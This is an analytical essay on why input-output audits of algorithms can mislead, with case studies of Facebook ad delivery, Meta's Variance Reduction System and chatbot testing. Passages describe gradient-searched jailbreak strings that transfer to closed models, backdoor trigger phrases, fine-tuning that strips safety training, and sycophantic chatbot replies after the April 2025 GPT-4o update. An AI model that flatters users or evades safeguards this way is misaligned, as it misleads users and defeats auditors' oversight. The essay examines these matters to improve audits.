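# Limits of input-output algorithmic audits when the audited party does not cooperate

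## What an input-output audit measures and what it takes for granted

In an input-output audit, the auditor evaluates an algorithm by sending it chosen inputs and studying the outputs, without seeing its code, training data or internal records. Many sources call this a black-box audit. Journalists, academics and regulators use it on search engines, advertising systems, hiring software and chatbots, often because the provider (the company or public body that runs the system) gives them no other access.

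An input-output audit depends on the provider's cooperation, even though much of its appeal is that the auditor doesn't need permission to run it. The provider has to answer the auditor the way it answers everyone else and leave the system unchanged during the test. For many questions, it also has to reveal who its users are. Without that cooperation, an auditor can still collect thousands of answers and compute a precise number, but the number may have little to do with the harm that prompted the audit.

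### From paired testers to fake accounts

Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace the method to American community groups of the 1950s, which sent pairs of testers to the same landlord or agent to ask about the same type of home. The two testers gave similar incomes and housing needs, differed visibly only in race, and separately recorded how the agent had treated them. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national version, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) describes about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopping for homes they had found in newspaper advertisements. Agents commonly told the Black testers that nothing was available.

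Researchers later replaced in-person testers with written applications, which let a handful of researchers do work that had taken HUD hundreds of testers. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe the best-known of these correspondence tests, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four invented résumés each. Employers called the Black applicants back much less often than equally qualified white ones.

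*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the technique to internet platforms. Its opening case was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines developed with IBM, which often put an American flight at the top of the list even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the ranking criteria to be made public. Without such an order, researchers must work from outside. Sandvig and colleagues described how they can survey users, send automated queries and save the results (scraping), run programs that pose as users (sock puppets), or pay real people to act as testers.

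They also warned that auditing a single company, such as Google, has an "inherently oppositional character". A housing audit measured a whole market, so no single landlord mattered much to the result. In the United States, scraping and fake accounts also exposed researchers to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms in public use, the earliest a 2012 study of online pricing. Search engines were the most common target, with 25 studies. In an early example from 2013, Latanya Sweeney analysed Google searches for 2,184 names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people.

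### Running an audit

In an input-output audit, the auditor chooses a property to check, prepares inputs, sends them to the system, records the answers and compares them with the property. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of a flight-search site that claims to rank flights by price. The property is that no flight appears above a cheaper one. The auditor runs repeated searches, and a single pair of flights in the wrong order is enough to show that the claim is false.

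Finding no faults proves much less than finding one. An image classifier accepts more possible images than anyone could submit, and a typical audit submits a few hundred. If a fault affects 1% of the inputs on the auditor's list, the chance of missing it in 300 random draws is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, which most people would accept. If the fault affects one input in 10,000, the chance of missing it is about 97%.

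Assembling the inputs can be the hardest part of an audit. Anyone can get airport names and dates for free, but an audit of a job-matching service needs résumés, and Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a judge might throw out results obtained by submitting real people's résumés without their consent. Some properties are also hard to define precisely. A rule against showing shocking videos, for example, is harder to check by machine than a rule against showing advertisements to children under nine. In such cases, an auditor may train a local imitation of the system on its recorded answers and study that instead, though this adds more guesswork.

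### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels that much of the later literature uses. A few terms help in understanding these levels. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given input, and its gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.

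| Access level | What the auditor receives | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output (black-box) | Answers to chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Part of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Gradient-guided attacks, study of internal representations, fine-tuning tests |
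| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results, help from staff | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the first three levels are nested, so an auditor with white-box access also has the other two. Outside-the-box access is separate, which matters because an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about the people who use it.

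### What the average is an average of

Write *h* for the system that the auditor queries, *x* for an input and *h(x)* for the answer. The auditor draws *n* inputs from a list of its own, *Q*, applies some measure *m* to each answer (1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, say) and takes the average:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(h(x_i)), \qquad x_i \sim Q$$

With more queries, this approaches the true average of *m* over *Q*. Real-world harm depends instead on *h′*, the system as the provider deploys it; *P*, the deployment population of people and inputs; and *W*, the surroundings (what users do with the answers, how competitors respond, and what other software is involved). *P* also changes over time, because people adapt their behaviour in response to the system.

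Getting from the average to a conclusion about harm therefore takes three assumptions:

- *Q* resembles *P*, at least in whatever respects affect the measure.
- The system under test is the deployed one, so that *h* and *h′* give the same answers.
- Harm can be read off the answers, without watching what happens in *W* afterwards.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's definition of algorithm audits, which Bandy quotes, includes the first two assumptions in the phrases "fixed algorithm" and "mock user population".

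The choice of *Q* can greatly change the gap an auditor measures. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a certain line and refuses everyone else. The auditor wants to measure the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Following the housing tests, the auditor invents applicants in two groups and gives both groups the same incomes. Wherever the line is, the lender approves both groups at the same rate, so the gap is 0. But if 70% of the real applicants in one group and 40% in the other have incomes above the line, the gap among real applicants is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

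The test correctly established that the lender treats applicants with equal incomes equally. In American legal terms, it found no disparate treatment, while the 0.30 reflects disparate impact, a difference in outcomes under a rule that never mentions the groups. The paired test was designed to detect disparate treatment. Vecchione and colleagues note that most audits of algorithms test for disparate impact, since many algorithms never take race or gender as an input, and that any such result depends entirely on the population used to measure it.

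The auditor needs a table of applicants' incomes by group, and the lender may well be the only one who can produce it. More queries would only make the auditor surer of the 0. White-box access would not help either, because an auditor who read the rule and knew the exact cutoff would still not know how many real applicants meet it.

The gap can also change when the lender's rule does not. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants from the second group clear the line. If word spreads and half of the 60 whom the lender would refuse stop applying, 40 of the remaining 70 succeed, about 57%. The gap among applicants shrinks to 0.13, although no more people have loans. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) includes an early form of this concern, that paired tests leave out whatever minority home-seekers do to avoid discrimination. HUD's studies had a related limitation,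 because they drew landlords from advertisements, and landlords who never advertise may discriminate more.

Auditors often do not disclose *Q*. The consultancy ORCAA examined automated assessments made by the hiring-software company HireVue and reported no bias, but according to Vecchione and colleagues, its report gave no details of the data behind the finding. New York City's law on automated hiring tools addresses *Q* by requiring an annual bias audit on records of real use and allowing invented test data only where those records are insufficient. But Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules give no guidance on how to generate the test data, and that an employer may leave out whole periods of its records as long as it discloses the choice.

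The assumption that *h* and *h′* match can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for police work. The testers replied that they had used 80% because it was the default. Both were real configurations of the product, and which one mattered depended on the settings police departments actually used. Querying the product from outside could not have revealed those settings.

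An audit can also fail because the provider wants it to. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) criticises most research on auditing for assuming truthful answers, and draws a comparison with the diesel scandal, in which cars cut their emissions whenever they detected a test. Meta's handling of its advertisement library in Japan is an example from an online platform. The paper also cites a theoretical result about large models. A provider could keep every answer it has already given an auditor and still change the rest of the model's behaviour as it likes, because a model with that many parameters can fit a few hundred fixed answers along with almost any other behaviour.

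Older audit studies also had difficulty inferring harm from answers. Vecchione and colleagues say a correspondence test offers a "thin slice", and cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and they found substantial further discrimination after the callback. With algorithms, people and other systems also act on the output. Judges, for example, follow the recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently, and may reintroduce bias that an audit of the software would not find. Interaction harm is harm that a system produces together with its users, a market or other systems, and that no single answer shows. An input-output audit can miss it completely even if every individual measurement is correct.

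### Is it enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that input-output access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their central point is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out. The worrying failures in modern AI models are rare and odd, such as those set off by a hidden trigger phrase or by a string of gibberish that disables the safeguards. Auditors pick inputs that seem relevant to them, so they tend to miss those they would never think to try. With access to the model's gradients, a search algorithm can look for such inputs directly. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed one.

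An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell whether a model is harmless or a filter is catching its harmful answers. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or removes the filter. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also undo most of a language model's safety training, and a white-box auditor can test for this by fine-tuning the model. A language model's explanations of its own decisions are weak evidence too, because they tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

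Outside-the-box access can also reveal facts that are hard to infer from a system's outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of a formula behind Facebook's news feed that, around 2017, gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. A tester with a thousand fake accounts might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but would have struggled to work out the formula from them.

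The case for white-box access is persuasive on rare failures and hidden capabilities. It is weaker on the benefits of interpretability, the study of a model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues suggest that if no classifier could predict a user's politics from a model's activations, this would be good evidence that the model does not pander to those politics. That may be true, but a classifier can also fail because it is a poor classifier, and they concede that the methods are imperfect. Their paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much each level of access improves an audit. Later experiments have tried to measure this by varying what the auditor can see. White-box access also does not help with an unknown *P*, as the lender example shows.

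Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but as a claim about source code alone it has some support. Sandvig and colleagues, who were not defending the platforms, had already concluded that reading code would seldom expose discrimination, because the behaviour arises from the code and the data together. Expert programmers had also disagreed publicly about what a published piece of Reddit's ranking code did. But providers can also withhold weights, user statistics and internal test results, and the argument against reading source code is not an argument against sharing these.

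Cen and Alur make a more careful case that query access is the least an auditor should have and often reveals a lot. The same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who inspects only the data or procedure cannot be sure what the finished system does. Querying the finished system gives evidence about that system itself. The same test also works on different models, even if their architectures differ, and an auditor can run it before release on situations that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur do not claim that query access is always enough. For example, it gives no insight into developers' intentions, which often matter in American law.

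They go too far when they describe the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee assumes that *h* and *h′* match, and their section on future work lists ways of ensuring this as an open concern.

Their analysis of the burden of proof is more useful. They treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the provider does best by handing over as little as possible, because too little evidence leaves the presumption in place. If the auditor presumes that the system does not comply, the provider needs the evidence and has a reason to supply it. In the lender's case, the 0 would stand under the first presumption, while the second would give the lender a reason to find its income tables.

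Le Merrer and Tredan note that query access is usually "more a constraint than a choice". They also warn that each extra fact the provider supplies makes the audit more efficient but gives the provider one more thing to lie about. They therefore want auditors to rely on as few of these facts as possible, and to have legal powers, such as access to data on the provider's servers, to check the ones they do use.

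### Why providers say no

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, including the protection of trade secrets. Cen and Alur rate the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI system, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies have become more restrictive about data and model designs as competition has grown. *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which the Polish employers' association ZPP published during the debate on the EU's AI Act, called a duty to reveal source code to market regulators disproportionate as drafted. Secrecy can also protect users. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote in 2014, Reddit published much of its code but kept one part of its voting system closed because spammers would otherwise have used it to rig the rankings.

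Logs and training data contain personal information, which European data-protection law allows people, including auditors, to handle only when doing so is necessary and proportionate. Security is also a concern, because someone who obtains a powerful model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot retrieve a leaked copy.

Casper and colleagues take these worries seriously and describe ways to address them. A provider can let auditors run white-box tools through a remote interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or host auditors in a secure room on site, much as nuclear facilities admit the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contract and professional rules. An AI company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors often hire them away. Casper and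 colleagues also list reasons for resisting deeper access that providers are slower to mention. It might expose poor performance or careless risk management, and the legal liability that comes with them.

The respectable reasons for withholding information also don't justify withholding all of it. Fear of a leak is a reason to guard weights, and privacy is a reason to guard records about individuals, but neither is much of a reason for the lender to withhold a table of incomes by group with the names removed.

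For now, the provider mostly decides how much access auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in early 2026 that outsiders' access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, was often limited to queries and depended on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, still described AI firms as reluctant to grant access to their models.

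## Facebook advertising: discrimination that arises during delivery

Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook for a few dollars, so outsiders can test its advertising system without asking for access. For years, critics concentrated on the targeting tool, which lets advertisers choose who may see an advertisement. In 2016, reporters at the news outlet ProPublica bought housing advertisements that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook then removed some targeting options. In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, it stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code.

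The advertiser's settings determine only who is eligible to see an advertisement. Facebook then picks which of those people see it, a stage known as delivery, and this can heavily skew the audience even when the settings are neutral.

### How an advertisement reaches a person

The advertiser supplies a picture, a headline, some text and a link, then chooses an audience, a budget and a goal such as clicks. Each time Facebook has a slot to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements whose audience includes that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the "total value" that decides the auction:

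$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Facebook usually also sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget. It does not tell the advertiser the bids or the predictions.

Leaving quality scores aside, suppose an advertiser bids 10 cents per click for a job advertisement. Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, so showing the advertisement is worth 0.20 cents for a man and 0.15 cents for a woman. If the best competing advertisement is worth 0.18 cents for every viewer, the job advertisement wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so a modest difference in predicted click rates produces an all-male audience.

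Now suppose the prediction is 2% for both, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the highest rival bid is worth 0.15 cents for men and 0.25 cents for women. The audience is again all male, even though the predictions are equal. A bid of 13 cents would be worth 0.26 cents for everyone, enough to show the ad to women too. Rival bids change from moment to moment, so real audiences rarely split this cleanly, but the example shows why a budget can affect who sees a job ad.

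### The 2019 experiments

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements to measure the effect of delivery alone. They never targeted by gender or race. For many of the gender tests, they uploaded 20 lists, each of a million randomly generated North American phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. They repeated key tests on all adult users in the United States. They used Facebook's own reports to count the men and women each advertisement had reached.

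Facebook does not report ad delivery by race, but it does report delivery by region, so the researchers used region as a proxy for race. They built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. The first audience combined 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas with 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. The second swapped the regions. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those.

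They first ran the same advertisement at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. Among all US users, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88. This fitted Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's explanation for why their own advertisements about careers in science and technology reached more men, although women clicked more often. Women cost more to reach, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions for them.

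The researchers then tested how an ad's content affects who sees it. With the same budget and the same neutral targeting, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience of over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached over 90% women. When the researchers blanked out everything except the link, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text and headline changed little, but the skew returned when they restored the picture.

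To test whether the first few viewers' clicks had steered Facebook towards one gender, the researchers swapped the two pictures six and a half hours into a run. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked. The researchers also made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square but the file still held the image. Among all US users, the audience was roughly 60% men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and 45% for the invisible "feminine" ones, about the same as for the visible versions. Since viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, this strongly suggests that Facebook's software was classifying images automatically and using the result to choose the audience.

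The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each:

- Lumber-industry jobs reached over 90% men and over 70% white users.
- Janitor jobs reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users.
- Supermarket cashier jobs reached, at the extreme, 85% women.
- Taxi jobs reached, at the extreme, 75% Black users.

All eleven ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same rival advertisers. If competition had been the only cause, the ads would have reached similar audiences.

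The racial figures for jobs are slightly less reliable than the gender figures, because the job advertisements ran on only one arrangement of the regions. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, the method would have counted that as racial skew. The housing tests avoided this problem by running every advertisement on both arrangements. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale, with little difference by gender. A plain advertisement that linked to Google's home page had about the same racial mix as the most heavily Black housing audiences. Skew should therefore be measured by comparing advertisements with each other rather than with an even split, since one group may have more matched accounts or spend more time online.

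HUD sued Facebook in March 2019, partly over its ad delivery system, and the company replied that the agency had "no evidence" that the system created discrimination. Within a week of the lawsuit, Ali and colleagues published results that countered this denial, though they did not claim that all lumberjack advertisements reach white men or that every skew is wrong.

### Why inspecting one part is not enough

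An auditor who inspected the targeting tool would have found eleven job advertisements with identical settings and no mention of race or gender. Stricter limits on the tool would not have reduced the discrimination. Ali and colleagues argue that such limits may increase the effect of delivery, because advertisers who cannot narrow their audience let Facebook decide more of who sees the advertisement.

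Querying the relevance model, which predicts clicks, would bring an auditor closer to measuring discrimination in delivery but could still give the wrong answer. In the worked example, equal predictions led to an all-male audience because of what rival advertisers were willing to pay. In the budget experiment, the share of men in the audience changed by more than ten percentage points although the advertisement stayed the same. A skewed prediction can also be harmless if the bid is high enough to win every auction. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento had already shown in theory that components that are fair separately can form an unfair system.

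The 2019 experiments detected the skew because the researchers ran their advertisements in the live market, with real users and real competing advertisers. They could therefore drop one of the three assumptions behind an ordinary query test, that the tested system matches the deployed one, and observe part of what happened after the model produced its output. They still chose the advertisements themselves and relied on Facebook to count the audience honestly.

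### Advertisements in real users' feeds

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) studied advertisements that real companies had bought. The researchers paid users to run a browser extension for three months. It recorded the advertisements in their desktop feeds and the targeting details that Facebook provides under "Why am I seeing this?". Of the 184 people enrolled between late 2021 and 2022, 132 contributed enough advertisements to analyse. The extension collected 88,509 different advertisements, and human coders sorted 32,587 of them into categories.

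The participants also rated advertisements from their own feeds. They disliked about half of those that the coders had classed as deceptive, clickbait or apparently against Facebook's rules, and 44% of those on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. The researchers called these four categories "problematic". Participants disliked 29% of neutral advertisements. The differences were statistically significant but small (effect size 0.15, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium).

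On average, 12% of the advertisements participants saw were problematic, though some people saw far more. Deceptive advertisements were more concentrated than neutral ones, with 36 participants receiving 80% of all deceptive showings, compared with 60 participants for the same share of neutral showings. The researchers estimated how exposure varied with each demographic characteristic, holding the others constant. They repeated the analysis on the advertisements, about a fifth of the total, whose buyers had kept the default audience of all US adults.

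| Group and type of advertisement | Difference across all advertisements | Difference across untargeted advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980, all problematic | +5.1 points (2 to 8) | +7.7 points (2 to 13) |
| Women, all problematic | −6.4 points (−9 to −4) | −5.9 points (−11 to −1) |
| Black participants, clickbait | +1.3 points (0 to 2) | +1.1 points, not significant |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive | +0.5 points, not significant | +2.8 points (1 to 5) |

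*Differences are in percentage points of a participant's advertisements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The untargeted column matters most here because those advertisers had excluded no adult in the country. The age gap there is large compared with the 12% average, and it cannot come from advertisers choosing older people. The results by race and ethnicity are less certain. Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, but the estimated difference falls only from 1.3 to 1.1 points in the untargeted data, where it is too uncertain to show whether a gap remains. The Hispanic result is based on 16 people. Women's lower exposure comes mostly from seeing fewer financial advertisements, a category that includes both expensive loans and ordinary savings accounts, so men's extra exposure is not all harmful.

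### Model, market or users?

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, competition between advertisers, and real differences in how often groups engage with an advertisement. The 2019 experiments showed that content and budget each affect the skew. Neither those experiments nor the panel study could determine how much each of the three causes contributed to a particular skew.

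The panel study slightly overstates its case when it attributes the skew in untargeted advertisements to Facebook's optimisation algorithms. Those advertisements also went through auctions, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not see advertisers' budgets. If few advertisers compete for older users, a low-budget clickbait campaign will reach many of them even when the relevance model treats every age alike.

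The effect of users' behaviour is even harder to isolate. The transparent pictures rule out reactions to those particular pictures, but not the influence of earlier clicks, because Facebook bases its predictions on past engagement. If women have clicked less on advertisements for lumber jobs, an accurate model will predict that they will click less on the next one, and a woman who wants the job may never see it. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Joachim Baumann and colleagues which implies that even a perfectly accurate predictor would skew delivery here, and that forcing equal delivery would reduce the system's performance.

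With Facebook's records of the bids, predictions and quality scores in each auction, including auctions an advertisement lost, an auditor could recalculate the winners using equal predictions for men and women and see how much of the gap remained. The result would be approximate, since rivals' bids would also adjust, but an ordinary advertiser lacks the data to attempt the calculation. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors privacy-protected access to the data behind total value. This access would help in choosing a remedy, because retraining an image classifier will do little to reduce a skew caused by prices.

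### The 2022 settlement

The US government obtained a remedy that acts directly on the audience, whatever caused the skew. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its housing advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing advertisements and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). According to the Justice Department, it also had to pay the maximum penalty under the Act, $115,054, a trivial sum for Meta. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department said that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

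VRS compares an advertisement's actual audience with its eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's settings. Let *e* be a group's share of all the advertisements recently shown to the eligible audience, and *d* its share of the showings of this particular one. The variance is half the sum of the differences across groups:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of an advertisement's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 0.1, or 10%, because one showing in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, Meta has to keep the variance within 10% for 91.7% of them by gender and for 81% by race. When the actual audience drifts from the eligible one, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) raises or lowers the bids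 for particular users. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

Roy Austin Jr, Meta's vice president of civil rights, said VRS followed "more than a year of collaboration with the DOJ" and built on Meta's longstanding efforts to protect against discrimination, in a statement quoted in 2023 by the investor site TipRanks. He promised to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. In earlier litigation, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". That argument is hard to reconcile with a system that changes bids, without telling the advertiser, to change who sees an advertisement.

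The settlement also provided for an external reviewer. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each housing advertisement, and Guidehouse uses them to recalculate the variance. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, receives no information on costs and runs no test advertisements, so it is unlikely to notice if the totals are wrong.

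Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements at $20 each, and switched VRS on for one of each pair by declaring it to be about housing. The advertisements were actually for things like hair products, golf and college degrees, since Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing advertisement. In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. Gender variance was below 5% in most cases even without VRS.

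The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of all their VRS advertisements. That estimate assumes that VRS works, which is what the experiment was testing. If VRS steered every advertisement to the same wrong mix, the variance would still look small. The researchers acknowledge the assumption and say they know of no more precise method available to outsiders. The experiment is good evidence that VRS makes audiences more alike, but weaker evidence that it meets the legal target.

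The findings on reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. VRS reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. For the hair-product advertisement, four of six tests showed levelling down, in which both groups saw less of it. The settlement permits this because its variance measure is based on showings, not people. An advertisement that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a gender variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly split.

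Meta can also choose which advertisements miss the targets. Using about 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public advertisement library as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all showings. They did not find that Meta does this, and the data Guidehouse receives might be enough to check whether it does.

### Audits since the settlement

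Meta extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, but voluntarily and without the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product advertisement under each label. Its audience was 43–44% Black when they declared it as housing and 55–60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, which is close to the 60–65% without VRS. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the results suggest that the voluntary version changes the audience much less than the housing version.

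They also tried splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. American housing, job and credit advertisers cannot use this method to correct discriminatory delivery, because the ban on discriminatory targeting means the platforms no longer let them target by demographic group.

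Corpus and Koenecke used a similar split in a state agency's Google campaign advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted half its audience to be women, but data from April to November 2024 showed that Google had consistently favoured users it labelled male. Although the advertiser cooperated fully, the researchers still had to rely on Google's guesses about gender, which were "unknown" for some users. Google offers no direct way to target those users, who are more likely than others to be poor or non-binary. The researchers' split budget included them and reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting only users labelled male or female.

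In 2024 researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California ran pairs of advertisements on Meta's platforms, one for a for-profit college and one for a public college. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Black users were more likely to get the for-profit advertisement and white users the public one. This pairing improves on comparing advertisements for lumberjacks and janitors, because both advertisements offer a college education and a general difference in interest in college cannot explain the result. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over its delivery of education advertisements. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* reports that the judge denied Meta's request to dismiss the case in full on July 24,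 2025. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had discriminated, but it allows the case to continue, which could give the Equal Rights Center access to Meta's internal records.

The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements in the Netherlands and five other countries, and found that Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, which helped bring the Dutch complaint, said in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) that the advertisements were for real vacancies and used gender-neutral pictures and wording. The skew therefore arose without the kind of stereotyped picture that had such a strong effect in 2019.

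The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on February 18, 2025 that Facebook's algorithm had reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). Global Witness could not say how much of the skew came from the model, the market or users' past clicks, but the decision did not depend on that. According to the CNN report carried by KVIA, the Institute ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary because the company had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. This is the reversed burden of proof that Cen and Alur describe.

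## Chatbots: harm that builds up over long use

In the Facebook experiments, researchers could count each showing of an advertisement as a separate event. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to divide up. Someone may talk to the same chatbot every day for months, and a reply that would be harmless to a new user can be dangerous to a person who has spent weeks losing touch with reality. But most chatbot tests send one prompt to a fresh session and grade one answer.

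### What a fresh session leaves out

Commercial chatbots carry information from one exchange to the next. ChatGPT stores memories of its users, and Google's Gemini can draw on their search history. Write $x_t$ for a user's message at step *t*, $c_t$ for the context the system has by then (earlier messages, stored memories, a profile of the user) and $y_t$ for the reply:

$$y_t = h(x_t, c_t)$$

Each reply becomes part of the next context. It may also change the user's mood or beliefs, and therefore their next message. A test in a fresh session covers only the case where the context $c_t$ is empty.

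In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the same models through an API that keeps no memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API tests and 35% of the tests in real accounts. Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, since consumer apps may also add their own instructions, but an auditor using the API would have missed the difference either way.

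In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without context from those conversations. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to take the user's side, compared with 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. Because the effect varies so much between models, an auditor cannot test a model without memory and then apply a standard correction.

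### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. When a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

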